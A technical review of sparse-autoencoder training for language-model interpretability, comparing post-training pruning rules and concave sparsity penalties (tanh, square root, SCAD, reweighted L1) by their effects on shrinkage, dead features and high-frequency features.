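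That was an informal impression, but Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the effect in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. For each feature, they gave a judge, either a person or a language model, four text snippets that activate it, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and one that doesn't. The judge had to pick the one that doesn't, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth than for the weakest, but even for the weakest it stayed well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75%.

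In a variant of the game, all five snippets activated the feature, and the odd one out came from a different tenth of the activations, ranked by strength. When four snippets came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. So weak activations carry some of a feature's meaning, but they often look different from strong ones.

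These results may make the weak activations of a baseline autoencoder look better than they are, because Paulo and Belrose used TopK autoencoders with k = 32, which had already removed the faintest activations. Gao and colleagues found signs that ReLU autoencoders have more spurious activations than TopK ones. They summarised each feature by simple token patterns and checked how many of its activations the patterns predicted. At a similar L0, the share predicted was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK features as for ReLU features, with only slightly more false positives.

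Weak activations may also look meaningless for a reason unrelated to noise. Bussmann, an interpretability researcher, points out that a feature in a model's last layer adds to a token's score in proportion to the feature's activation, and that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. If a feature makes one token three times as likely relative to another, the same feature at five times the strength makes it 3⁵ = 243 times as likely. So a weak activation may represent the same thing as a strong one and still barely affect the output. This applies mainly to late layers, since later computation changes the effect of earlier features.

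### Four pruning rules

The 2024 post compared four ways of choosing which activations to delete. The settings below are its examples.

| Rule | What it sets to zero |
|---|---|
| Lowest k per input | The k weakest active features on each input |
| Share of maximum | Activations below, say, 10% of that feature's largest activation |
| Quantile | The weakest 10%, say, of each feature's activations |
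| Global threshold | Every activation below one level, such as 0.1 |

The global threshold gave the lowest language-model cross-entropy loss at a given L0. Two of the other rules adapt to the feature, which seems sensible because some features are on average ten times as strong as others. The post doesn't explain why the global threshold did better, but the algebra of squared error suggests a reason.

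Suppose a feature with direction d has activation a, and let r be the residual, x − x̂. Deleting the feature changes the residual to r + ad. Since d has length one, the squared error changes by

‖r + ad‖² − ‖r‖² = a² + 2a(r · d)

If the residual has no component along d, deleting the activation increases the squared error by a², regardless of which feature or input it came from. Deleting the smallest activations across the whole dataset therefore adds the least error for a given number of deletions, and this is what a global threshold does.

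The adaptive rules add more error for the same number of deletions. Suppose one feature's activations reach 30 and another's reach 0.9. A cut at 10% of the maximum deletes an activation of 2.9 from the first, which adds a squared error of 8.41, but keeps an activation of 0.1 in the second, where deletion would have added only 0.01. The quantile rule deletes a tenth of every feature's activations even if all of them are strong. Deleting the lowest k per input removes as many features from an input with a few strong ones as from an input with a long tail of weak ones.

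This argument concerns squared error and ignores overlap between features, while the comparison used cross-entropy loss. The post's comparison also covered only one autoencoder. Still, a single global threshold has since become routine for BatchTopK autoencoders. During training, they keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, and when training ends, they switch to one fixed threshold for all features.

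### Does pruning only remove noise?

In the post, the global threshold halved L0 and raised cross-entropy loss by about 0.08. The autoencoder had four times as many features as the activation vector has entries and was trained on 400 million tokens. This increase in loss raises perplexity by about 8%, which is noticeable but small for removing half of the active features. Autoencoders trained with other L1 coefficients behaved similarly.

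The experiment also tested whether weak activations model noise, meaning variation in the activation vector that doesn't affect the language model's predictions. If they do, deleting them should raise the squared error, because the noise is part of the vector, but leave the cross-entropy loss about the same. Both rose together, and the post concludes that weak activations matter about as much for the model's predictions as for reconstruction.

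This is good evidence that weak activations do more than model noise, but weaker evidence that each one represents something real. An autoencoder may use several weak activations together to correct an error left by its strong features. Deleting them would then hurt the predictions even though none of them represents anything on its own. A stricter test would compare the damage from pruning with the damage from a random change of the same size.

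Shrinkage is another reason to expect some damage, because a cut-off that looks tiny on the autoencoder's scale can delete features of moderate strength. In the one-feature derivation with an offset of 0.512, an activation of 0.1 corresponds to a true strength of 0.612. Deleting it raises the squared error from 0.512² to 0.612², an increase of about 0.112. Deleting an unshrunken activation of 0.1 would increase it by only 0.01.

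By contrast, a 2024 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes many small activations in its own autoencoders that inflate L0 without being very important for reconstruction or loss recovered. The disagreement could be partly about scale. At a site like Gemma-7B's residual stream, an increase of 0.08 would barely change loss recovered, so someone using that measure could reasonably call the activations unimportant.

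### A weak penalty followed by a threshold

In the idealised case, the L1 penalty sets activations below λ/2 to zero and subtracts λ/2 from the rest. A cut-off applied after training can do some of this thresholding without subtracting anything from the activations it keeps.

Two autoencoders can both keep only features with a true strength above 0.5. The first uses a penalty large enough to produce an offset of 0.5. The second has an offset of only 0.1, and a cut-off at 0.4 removes its weak activations after training.

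| True strength | Strong penalty | Weak penalty, then cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

L0 is the same for both, but each surviving feature contributes a squared error of 0.25 under the strong penalty and 0.01 under the weak one.

Gao and colleagues tested this on trained ReLU autoencoders by replacing the activation function with either a fixed cut-off or TopK, then plotting squared error against L0 for many settings. They found that training with a low L1 penalty and then thresholding "sometimes" gave lower squared error than using a higher penalty to reach a similar L0 directly, so this is a useful option more than a general rule.

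For ReLU autoencoders, the curves for the fixed cut-off and TopK coincided. In the 2024 post, a global threshold beat a per-input rule, but that rule was different from TopK. It deletes the same number of active features on every input, however many there are, whereas TopK keeps the same number. Gao and colleagues also scaled all inputs to the same length, which makes one cut-off more nearly equivalent across inputs.

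The team credits Google DeepMind with finding the same thing independently. The gradient-pursuit experiments discarded the encoder, so they don't directly match this fix, but a second check does. The team kept the original encoder, set all but its k largest activations to zero, and varied k. This supported a similar conclusion, though the update gives no figures for it. The team suggested training autoencoders at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and reducing it afterwards. Keeping only the k largest activations was one of the simpler ways to reduce it.

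### Training L0 and the learned directions

Less shrinkage is only part of why this can work, since weaker penalties also gave better decoder directions in the gradient-pursuit experiments. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) offer an explanation from toy data with known true features. Their smallest example has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four.

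An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. Another autoencoder started with the correct directions, but training it at an L0 of 1.8 moved it away from them. Four of the directions each absorbed a piece of the fifth feature, which tends to occur with the other four. When an autoencoder has too few active features to describe an input, letting one feature stand in for part of another lowers the squared error. If the features tend not to occur together, the directions absorb negative pieces instead.

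A larger example, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, is directly relevant to pruning after training. The researchers built an autoencoder with correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5, which gave a squared error of 4.88. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had wrong directions but a lower squared error of 2.73.

Training with a weak penalty and raising the thresholds afterward avoids the pressure to mix features. But an autoencoder trained directly at the lower L0 can have lower squared error because its features are mixed. A curve of fidelity against sparsity would then make the worse features look better. That may be one reason Gao and colleagues only sometimes saw an advantage from raising thresholds after training, although they didn't test this.

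A weaker penalty isn't always better either. In the same toy data, training at an L0 of 18 also mixed features together, though many directions were still correct, while at an L0 of 5 every direction was degraded. These experiments used BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, so applying their results to the L1 penalty is an extrapolation, but it fits the gradient-pursuit results.

The choice of training penalty matters this much because raising the threshold later can't correct the penalty's effects. It can't separate mixed directions, detect true features that the encoder misses, or restore lost magnitude. In the table above, the feature of strength 2 still reads 1.9. Refitting the surviving features without a penalty would address the lost magnitude, and Belloni and Chernozhukov's regression simulations suggest applying the threshold before refitting.

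### Leave-one-out pruning

In 2026, Bussmann described a rule that keeps or removes an activation based on whether the reconstruction needs it, whereas a cut-off uses only the activation's strength. AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude found the rule while trying to raise an autoencoder's score on a synthetic benchmark.

1. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute the residual r.
2. For each active feature, with activation a and direction d, compute the score s = r · d + a‖d‖².
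3. Keep the activation if s is above a threshold τ, and set it to zero otherwise.

The score measures how much of direction d would be left in the residual if only that feature were missing. If d has length one, the score is also the magnitude that would best fit the input with all other features held fixed.

Two features can have the same activation, say 0.3, but different scores. For the first, r · d is 0.1, so a slightly higher activation would improve the reconstruction. Its score is 0.4, and deleting it would raise the squared error by 0.15. For the second, r · d is −0.25, because other features already cover most of that direction. Its score is 0.05, and deleting it would lower the squared error by 0.06. A τ of 0.2 separates the two features, which a cut-off on their activations could not do.

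The score also corrects for shrinkage in the idealised case. If only one feature is active, with true strength g, its activation is g − λ/2 and the residual contains the other λ/2, so its score is exactly g. But the rule uses the score only to decide which activations to keep and doesn't change their values, so they remain shrunk.

Making all the decisions at once keeps the rule's compute low but can cause mistakes. Suppose two features have the same direction and each has an activation of 1, but the input contains only 1 unit of that direction in total. Each feature looks unnecessary given the other and scores zero, so a τ of zero deletes both, even though deleting only one would have given a perfect reconstruction.

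The evidence for the rule comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built from 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among them. Because the true features are known, the benchmark can use F1 to score how well each autoencoder feature's activity matches that of its best-matching true feature. F1 combines precision (how often the true feature is present when the autoencoder's feature is active) with recall (how often the autoencoder's feature is active when the true one is present). A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. The best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88, against 0.974 for classifiers trained on the correct answers.

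Bussmann reported an F1 of 0.989 with leave-one-out pruning, which removed roughly a third of the active features. That is higher than the supervised classifiers scored, but it reflects the whole system, including how the autoencoder was trained, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. The agents were also optimizing the score on this one artificial dataset, so some of the gain may not carry over to others.

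The benchmark's standard settings also favor pruning. When a true feature is present, its average strength is between 4 and 5, and it usually varies by only about half a unit. Genuine weak activations are therefore rare, so a rule that deletes weak or redundant activations does little harm. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary more, F1 fell for every type of autoencoder they tested, because weak but genuine activations became hard to distinguish from interference between overlapping features. If language models contain many such activations, as the rise in cross-entropy loss in the 2024 post suggests they might, pruning will do more harm there. Bussmann had not tried the rule on SAEBench, which uses autoencoders trained on real language models.

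## How a concave penalty treats weak and strong activations

Unlike refitting and thresholding, a concave penalty changes the training loss. It replaces the sum of the activations with a sum of φ(aᵢ), where φ rises quickly near zero and then flattens.

### The slope rule

For one feature of true strength g, with a correct decoder direction and no interference, the loss is now

(a − g)² + λφ(a)

At any positive minimum the slope of this expression is zero, so 2(a − g) + λφ′(a) = 0, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Rearranging gives

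a = g − λφ′(a)/2

An active feature's activation falls below its unpenalized value by half of λ times the penalty's slope at the penalized activation. The penalty's height affects whether the feature should be active at all, but not the size of this shortfall.

**L1** uses φ(a) = a, which has a slope of 1 everywhere, so it reduces activations by the constant λ/2 derived earlier. L1 is a stand-in for the count of active features. That count has a slope of zero at every positive activation, so penalizing it directly would cause no shrinkage.

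**The square root** has φ(a) = √a and a slope of 1/(2√a), so

a = g − λ/(4√a)

The loss halves each time the activation quadruples. It never reaches zero.

**Tanh** is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Researchers at Anthropic studied the penalty (A/B) tanh(Ba), which has its own coefficient A in place of λ. Its slope is A sech²(Ba), where sech² equals 1 at zero and then falls off exponentially, so

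a = g − (A/2) sech²(Ba)

A sets how strongly the penalty pushes a barely active feature toward zero, and B sets how quickly that push weakens as the activation grows. The penalty is meant to match L1 for features that are close to activating, without shrinking strong activations.

### Three penalties with the same threshold

A fair comparison needs penalties that switch off the same features. Under L1 a feature becomes active when g passes λ/2. Under tanh it becomes active when g passes A/2, provided that AB is below about 2.6. (Above that, the penalty bends sharply enough for the best output to jump.)

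The square root always produces a jump. Its slope is infinite at zero, so a tiny activation is never worth its cost, and the feature should stay off until a sizeable activation pays for itself. Switching it off gives a loss of g². A positive activation breaks even when

a² − 2ag + λ√a = 0, or g = a/2 + λ/(2√a)

The slope rule also requires g = a + λ/(4√a). Both equations hold only at a = (λ/2)^(2/3), which corresponds to

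g = 1.5 (λ/2)^(2/3)

As g passes this level, the best output jumps from zero to two thirds of g.

To put all three thresholds at 0.5, L1 needs λ = 1, the square root needs λ ≈ 0.385, and tanh can use A = B = 1. Solving the equations numerically gives these outputs:

| True strength | L1 | Square root | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
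| 2 | 1.50 | 1.93 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 3.95 | 4.00 |

The tanh and square-root penalties both nearly remove the shrinkage of strong features, but they differ on weak ones. Just above the threshold, tanh shrinks features about as much as L1 does, because its slope there is almost the same. The square-root penalty returns 0.46 for a feature of strength 0.6. Tanh shrinks features less than the square root only above a strength of about 1.7.

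The penalties also differ in how much they distort the ratios between features. A feature of strength 4 is four times as strong as a feature of strength 1, but it appears 7 times as strong under L1, 6 times under tanh and 4.4 times under the square root. Exact values for strong activations don't help much in comparing features if weak activations are still shrunk.

The right values for all these coefficients depend on the scale of the data. Multiplying every input by 10 means that, to give the same result, λ must be ten times as large for L1 and about 32 times as large for the square root. For tanh, A must be ten times as large and B a tenth as large. A setting that works in one layer of a language model may therefore behave quite differently in another layer with larger activations.

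### Where these penalties come from

Anthropic took the tanh penalty from *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008), which tests fifteen measures against six criteria. Several of the criteria come from economics, where the same mathematics describes unequal wealth. Under one of these, the Robin Hood criterion, moving some of a large value to a smaller one should make a list less sparse. L1 fails this test because moving 1 from the 5 to the 1 in (0, 1, 3, 5) gives (0, 2, 3, 4), and both lists sum to 9. Tanh and powers below 1, such as the square root, pass.

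A strictly concave penalty discourages duplicate features in a sparse autoencoder because splitting an activation between them increases the total penalty. Suppose two features have nearly the same direction and could share an activation of 4 as 2 + 2. With the coefficients from the table, the L1 penalty is 4 either way. The square-root penalty rises from 0.77 for one feature to 1.09 for two, and the tanh penalty rises from 1.00 to 1.93. *Nonconvex Penalization for Sparse Neural Networks* (Pieper and Petrosyan, 2020) reports the corresponding problem in small networks trained with an L1 penalty on the output weights. The networks tended to form clusters of near-identical units with small weights, since L1 did not favor merging them.

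Only the Gini index, a measure of inequality, met all six of Hurley and Rickard's criteria, while tanh met two. But they were judging how well each measure describes a list of numbers, so their ranking is weak evidence about which one works best as a training penalty.

An older candidate is log(1 + a²). *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of methods for learning features from data, credits it to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on sparse coding. Its slope falls for large activations, but near zero the function is almost flat, like a². With λ = 1, it shrinks a true strength of 0.5 to about 0.26 instead of zero. Hurley and Rickard likewise note that this measure spreads energy among small values. It is concave only above a = 1, so it is a poor model for a penalty that has to switch features off.

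Statisticians worked out which slopes do the job. Lv and Fan (2009), in *A unified approach to model selection and sparse recovery*, describe three properties that Fan and Li had asked of a penalized estimate in 2001. In the notation used here, all three depend on the quantity

a + λφ′(a)/2

which, by the slope rule, is the true strength that leads to an activation of a.

- **Sparsity:** the quantity must stay above zero, so that weak features get an activation of exactly zero.
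- **Unbiasedness:** the slope φ′ must fade for large a, so that strong features keep their magnitude.
- **Continuity:** the quantity must be smallest at a = 0, so that a small change in the data can't make the output jump.

L1 lacks unbiasedness. According to *Statistical Challenges with High Dimensionality*, every power below 1, including the square root, lacks continuity. Tanh with A = B = 1 has all three properties, although Fan and Li proposed a different penalty, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation). SCAD has the same slope as L1 up to the threshold. The slope then falls linearly to zero, usually at 3.7 times the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, SCAD reduces a strength of 1 to 0.5, as L1 does, and leaves any strength above 1.85 unchanged.

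Continuity may matter less for an autoencoder than for a regression. Fan and Li wanted continuity to avoid unstable predictions, but a feature that jumps from 0 to 0.33 as its concept appears isn't obviously worse than one that rises gradually from zero. Activations in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders also jump.

Another approach keeps L1 but changes its weights. *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (2007) uses the penalty log(1 + a/ε), whose slope is 1/(a + ε). It approaches the penalty's minimum by solving a series of weighted L1 problems, and each round sets a value's weight to the slope at its current estimate. For g = 4 with λ = ε = 1, an ordinary L1 fit gives 3.5. The weight drops from 1 to 1/4.5, and the next fit gives 3.89. One more round gives 3.90, where the estimate settles.

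Chaudhry and colleagues brought reweighting into sparse autoencoders in 2026. Fitting repeatedly for every token would take too much compute, so they give each feature one weight, based on a running average of its activation. A feature with a high average gets a small weight, so its activations shrink less.

A penalty based on a feature's running average treats rare features differently from a concave penalty, because the average includes the inputs where the feature is off. A feature with strength 4 on one input in a thousand averages 0.004, while a feature with strength 0.5 on a tenth of inputs averages 0.05, so the weak, common feature gets the lighter penalty. A concave penalty would favour the strong feature, since it is applied to each activation separately.

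In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-70m, plain L1 reduced magnitude by up to about 25% at an L0 of about 22. Reweighting alone often collapsed, so their final design adds a small penalty on squared activations for stability. At an L0 of about 128, this design scored 0.876 on their shrinkage measure, where higher is better, compared with 0.954 for a TopK autoencoder. In theory the weights remove the bias from strong features, but a noticeable amount evidently remained after training.

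### Local optima

The L1 problem is convex if the decoder is fixed and the activations can be chosen freely for each input, so descending the loss always leads to the best solution. A concave penalty can create extra local minima even with a single feature.

The square root penalty makes an activation of zero a local minimum for every true feature strength g, because its slope is infinite at zero. For g = 4 and λ = 0.385, the loss is 16 at zero and about 0.77 at the best activation, 3.95. Yet gradient descent starting below about 0.0006 would move the activation to zero and keep it there.

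Training can also leave a feature active when zero would be better. For g = 0.45 the best output is zero, but an activation that starts high settles at about 0.26. So which features end up active depends partly on where training started. Pieper and Petrosyan found the same problem for whole networks. With a power penalty whose exponent is below 1, a network with no active units is always a local solution, so they could not guarantee that a local solution fits the data. They chose penalties with a finite slope at zero instead.

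Overlapping features also create valleys in the loss under tanh. Lv and Fan show that a solution is a stable local minimum if the squared error curves upward more strongly than the penalty curves downward. For two features with cosine similarity c, the upward curvature is weakest when one activation rises as the other falls, where it equals 2(1 − c). The downward curvature of tanh with A = B = 1 peaks at 0.77, at activations near 0.66. If c is above about 0.62, two features with activations near 0.66 can't both stay there, because the loss falls when one grows and the other shrinks.

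Dropping one of the two features is useful if they are duplicates. If they represent related concepts that are both present, the penalty may still keep one and drop the other, and the starting point can determine which. L1 adds no downward curvature, so it doesn't create this competition.

Training an autoencoder is non-convex even with an L1 penalty. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that it is also non-convex without a sparsity penalty, because training adjusts the encoder and decoder together. Their smallest example has two true features and two learned ones. One learned feature responds to both true features and reconstructs each as an equal mixture of the two, while the other is dead. The reconstruction is poor, but the gradient is zero, so training can stay there.

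A concave penalty makes an already difficult optimisation harder. According to *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), penalties closer to a true count of active features are harder to optimise and can have many poor local minima, while L1 is easier to minimise but may leave more features active for the same error. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that their early runs with low powers got stuck, so they started from L1 and lowered the power during training.

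### Features that die early

The beginning of training is the riskiest time for a feature, because its direction is still mostly wrong. If a learned direction has cosine similarity c with the true one, the squared error becomes

(a − cg)² + g²(1 − c²)

The second term doesn't depend on a, so the feature behaves as if its strength were cg. A feature with true strength 4 and c = 0.1 has an effective strength of 0.4. This is below the threshold in the table, so the best output is zero under all three penalties.

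L1 alone can kill features. Anthropic reports that its wide autoencoders contain a large cluster of features that almost never fire, and attributes this to L1 switching features off before they learn a useful direction. Once a feature's ReLU outputs zero on every input, the feature gets no gradient and cannot improve.

The square root makes this worse because its push toward zero grows as the activation shrinks. With the table's coefficients, L1 pushes with a constant force of 1, while the square root's force is 1.9 at an activation of 0.01 and 19 at 0.0001. Suppose the feature of strength 4 has reached c = 0.25, which gives an effective strength of 1. Under L1, even the faintest activation now grows, but under the square root, an activation below about 0.009 still shrinks to zero. Tanh never pushes harder than L1 at the same threshold, so it should add no risk at this stage.

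Chaudhry and colleagues faced a version of this problem. In their design, a feature that activates little early on has a low running average, which raises its penalty and keeps its activation low. They therefore start with uniform L1 and phase in the weights later.

The blog post *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* tried the penalty a/(a + ε) on GPT-2 small, an early open language model from OpenAI. Lv and Fan had studied the same function in regression, apart from a constant factor. Its slope is

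φ′(a) = ε/(a + ε)²

With the post's main setting of ε = 0.2, the penalty's slope is 5 at zero and about 0.01 at an activation of 4. A smaller ε brings the penalty closer to a count of active features but leaves less gradient on strong activations. An autoencoder with ε = 0.05 had slightly lower error but needed more training data to reach it.

One of the post's autoencoders had a 6% lower L0 and about 30% lower squared error than an L1 reference. It also had only 94 dead features, while the reference had 3,777. But its loss included a separate term that penalized features for firing too rarely, and without that term, many features died and the error rose sharply. The low number of dead features is therefore not evidence that the concave penalty itself doesn't kill features.

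### What a ReLU encoder can reproduce

The table shows the best activation for each strength, but an autoencoder has to produce its activations with a one-pass ReLU encoder. For one isolated feature, that encoder's output can only be

a = ReLU(rg + b)

which is zero up to some point and a straight line after it. This fits L1 perfectly, with r = 1 and b = −λ/2. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) makes the same observation, that a ReLU with a bias behaves like the shrinking function that belongs to an L1 penalty.

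The ideal output has a different shape under the concave penalties. For tanh, it is a curve that starts at the threshold and bends toward a = g, and for the square root, it has a jump. A straight line through the ideal tanh outputs for strengths 1 and 4 reaches zero at a strength of 0.39 instead of 0.5. The corresponding line for the square root reaches zero at 0.12, so an encoder that gets the strong activations right would also respond to a great deal of weak interference. Lowering its bias to exclude the interference would shrink the strong activations again.

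A trained encoder will settle on some compromise between these. The slope rule still holds for it, but only on average. Changing the bias b moves every active output by the same amount, so at a minimum the gains and losses over all inputs where the feature is active must cancel:

average of (g − a) = (λ/2) × average of φ′(a)

A concave penalty therefore reduces a feature's average shrinkage if most of its activations are strong. If many are weak, the average slope can stay high, and the strong activations may shrink more than one would expect from the table.

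Overlap between features makes exact agreement impossible under any of the penalties, including L1. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-layer encoder of this kind can't recover every sparse combination of features once there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together. This holds even when a slower algorithm could recover them all. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's activations and the best possible ones. The gap arises because the encoder's outputs before the bias and ReLU are a linear function of x, so they can vary in only as many independent ways as x has dimensions.

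A better search after training may not make up for this. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared autoencoders with sparse coding, which solves an L1 problem separately for each input, and found that autoencoders did worse even where theory guarantees exact recovery. Replacing a trained encoder with an iterative solver, while keeping the decoder, did not close the gap with sparse coding that learned its own directions, so the autoencoder's directions had become the bottleneck. A new penalty changes those directions as well as the magnitudes, and the one-feature formulas can't predict whether the directions will improve.

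## The tanh penalty and its high-frequency features

Anthropic tested the tanh penalty on language-model activations and reported the results in a short note in February 2024. Its researchers believed that shrinkage was partly why their autoencoders recovered less of the MLP's loss than they had hoped. Tanh gave a Pareto improvement over L1 on the usual measures of L0 and loss recovered, "often by a wide margin", but the features were much harder to interpret.

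The researchers traced this to high-frequency features. The tanh autoencoders had many more of them than the L1 autoencoders, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of tokens, considerably more than under L1. They varied A and B over a wide range and tried several small changes to the architecture, but nothing fixed the problem, and they set the penalty aside. The note is informal and includes no curves or feature counts, so it is hard to judge how large the gain or the problem was.

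### Why a stronger penalty did not help

Anthropic's researchers considered the theory that L1 prevents high-frequency features because it keeps pushing down on strong activations, where tanh stops. In its simplest version, what matters is the total push a feature receives. For a feature active on a fraction p of tokens, the average push per token is

p × λ × (average of φ′(a) while the feature is active)

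Take a feature that is active on half of all tokens with an activation of 4. Under L1 with λ = 1, the push is 0.5. Under tanh with A = B = 1 it is about 0.0007, because the penalty is almost flat at 4. If this were the whole explanation, a large enough increase in the tanh penalty should have eliminated the high-frequency features, and it did not. (Any penalty will switch off every feature if it is strong enough, so the finding presumably applies to settings at which the autoencoder is still useful.)

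A more promising explanation comes from later work on JumpReLU autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined some that they had trained with a penalty on L0 itself. L0 depends only on the features' mean frequency, not on how widely the frequencies vary. With 1,000 features, an L0 of 20 could mean that every feature is active on 2% of tokens, or that 20 features are active on half of all tokens and the other 980 on about 1% each. If the second arrangement reconstructs better, a penalty on L0 doesn't discourage it.

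The same reasoning should apply to tanh. Once an activation is well above 1/B, its penalty is close to the maximum of A/B, so each active feature adds nearly the same amount. As A/B rises, the first activations to disappear are those that reduce the error least. If the penalty levels off quickly, activating a feature of strength g reduces the loss roughly when g² exceeds A/B. A rare feature of strength 1 then disappears when A/B passes 1, while a frequent feature of strength 5 survives until A/B reaches 25. Under L1, the same two features disappear at λ = 2 and λ = 10, which is only a fivefold increase. A stronger tanh penalty could therefore lower L0 substantially while leaving the frequent features in place. This assumes that Anthropic's high-frequency features had strong activations, which the note does not establish.

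The experiment is a warning against choosing autoencoders by L0 and reconstruction alone, since tanh did better on both and still produced worse features. Adding an average interpretability score may not be enough either. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most features represent specific pairs of adjacent tokens, while a small remainder, as many as the input has dimensions, reconstructs everything else. Suppose that 16,000 features score 0.9 for interpretability and are each active on 0.01% of tokens, and that 1,000 features score zero and are each active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.85. Weighting each feature by its frequency gives 0.003, which describes the features active on a typical token much better. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted average as well.

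### Farrell's two-part penalty

Other concave penalties gave mixed evidence about high-frequency features. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, the 2024 post by Farrell that tested a/(a + ε), combined this penalty with a second term that acts on each feature's frequency s:

λ_min Σ ReLU(log₁₀ s_min − log₁₀ s)

With s_min at 10⁻⁵, the term is zero for any feature active on more than one token in 100,000, and it rises by one unit for each factor of ten below that frequency. It is meant to prevent dead features and does not penalize frequent ones. A single batch of 4,096 tokens is too small to measure such low frequencies, so Farrell averaged each feature's frequency over recent training steps.

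Farrell trained five autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, each with a different weight on the concave penalty, and compared them with an existing L1 autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 11 | 3,777 |
| Concave, weakest penalty | 19.34 | 7.0 | 79 |
| Concave, second | 16.94 | 7.4 | 86 |
| Concave, third | 13.76 | 7.8 | 94 |
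| Concave, fourth | 10.95 | 8.7 | 161 |
| Concave, strongest penalty | 9.27 | 9.3 | 218 |

The last three beat the reference on both L0 and squared error. The sparsest has 37% fewer active features and 15% less error. Farrell found similar improvements at layers 2 and 9.

A commenter asked whether the gains came from the concave penalty or just from having fewer dead features. Farrell replied that ordinary L1 with the frequency term gave an error similar to the full method's, but at about twice the L0. Since both autoencoders had protection against dead features, this comparison suggests that the concave penalty itself contributed to the gains.

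However, some of that contribution may have come from high-frequency features. Farrell reported that one of the new autoencoders had seven features active on more than 20% of tokens, while the reference had none. The commenter considered 20% very high and worried that the better scores might come from features with several unrelated meanings. The commenter suggested looking at examples across each feature's whole range of activations, since a second meaning often appears only among the weak activations.

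Farrell responded with a list of nine features active on more than 10% of tokens:

| Share of tokens | Farrell's reading |
|---|---|
| 99.2% | Every token except the marker at the start of the text |
| 62.7%, 37.0%, 33.7% | Position in the text, possibly with other information |
| 22.0% | Second token of a sentence, then more weakly on the next few |
| 17.1% | Unclear, maybe several meanings |
| 12.7% | Tokens just after "the", "an" or "a" |
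| 12.7% | Tokens just after a comma |
| 10.9% | Nouns |

Several of these interpretations also held for weak activations, with exceptions. Farrell still thought that some of the features probably had more than one meaning, and suggested that longer training might improve them.

The frequencies add up to about 3.1, so about three of these nine features are active on an average token. L0 in the five autoencoders ranged from 9.3 to 19.3. Nine features out of 24,576 therefore accounted for roughly a sixth to a third of all feature activations, which makes their interpretation matter far more than their number suggests.

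The rest of the features did not look unusual. About 10% had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some feature of the L1 reference, and 32% were above 0.8. Farrell got roughly the same figures when comparing two of the new autoencoders with each other, so much of the difference from the reference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

Farrell also tried tanh, which worked reasonably well, though less well than a/(a + ε), and did not produce high-frequency features. This conflicts with Anthropic's result, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is the scale of the activations. Farrell used tanh(a), which is almost a straight line for small inputs (tanh(0.3) is 0.291), so it would behave much like L1 on small activations.

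### Tanh with a JumpReLU encoder

Anthropic returned to tanh within a year. In January 2025, Anthropic published a training recipe that applies a tanh penalty to a JumpReLU autoencoder, whose features each have a learned threshold and pass any value above it unchanged. If every decoder column has length one, the sparsity term is

λ Σ tanh(4aᵢ)

with 20 as a reasonable default for λ. In the earlier notation, this means B = 4 and A = 80.

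These settings make the penalty a close approximation to a count. At an activation of 1, tanh(4a) has already reached 0.999, so nearly every active feature adds 20 to the loss regardless of its strength. In the one-feature case, activating a feature pays off only when its true strength exceeds √20, or about 4.5. The slope at that strength is practically zero, so the penalty causes no shrinkage. (The recipe scales inputs to an average length of √d. With 4,096 dimensions that is 64, so 4.5 is a modest strength.)

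The best output therefore jumps from zero to the feature's true strength. A JumpReLU encoder can reproduce this jump exactly, but a ReLU encoder cannot. This may be why tanh was more useful in the new design, although Anthropic did not give this reason for the choice.

The jump makes training difficult because it has no usable gradient with respect to the threshold. Anthropic uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true gradient near the threshold with an artificial one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used such an estimator to train only the thresholds, while Anthropic lets it affect all of the autoencoder's parameters.

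The recipe also includes several protections against features dying early. Anthropic sets the initial encoder biases so that about 10,000 features are active on each input, and raises λ from zero to its final value over all of training. An additional loss term penalizes inactive features according to how far they fall below their thresholds, so even a feature that never fires can become active. The term's coefficient is only 3 × 10⁻⁶, because almost every feature is inactive on almost every input and the penalties add up. Anthropic found the term extremely helpful for reducing dead features.

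The January note does not discuss high-frequency features, and Anthropic had not tested each part of the recipe separately. Others have still used the recipe, including Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who followed it for the JumpReLU autoencoders in their experiments on L0.

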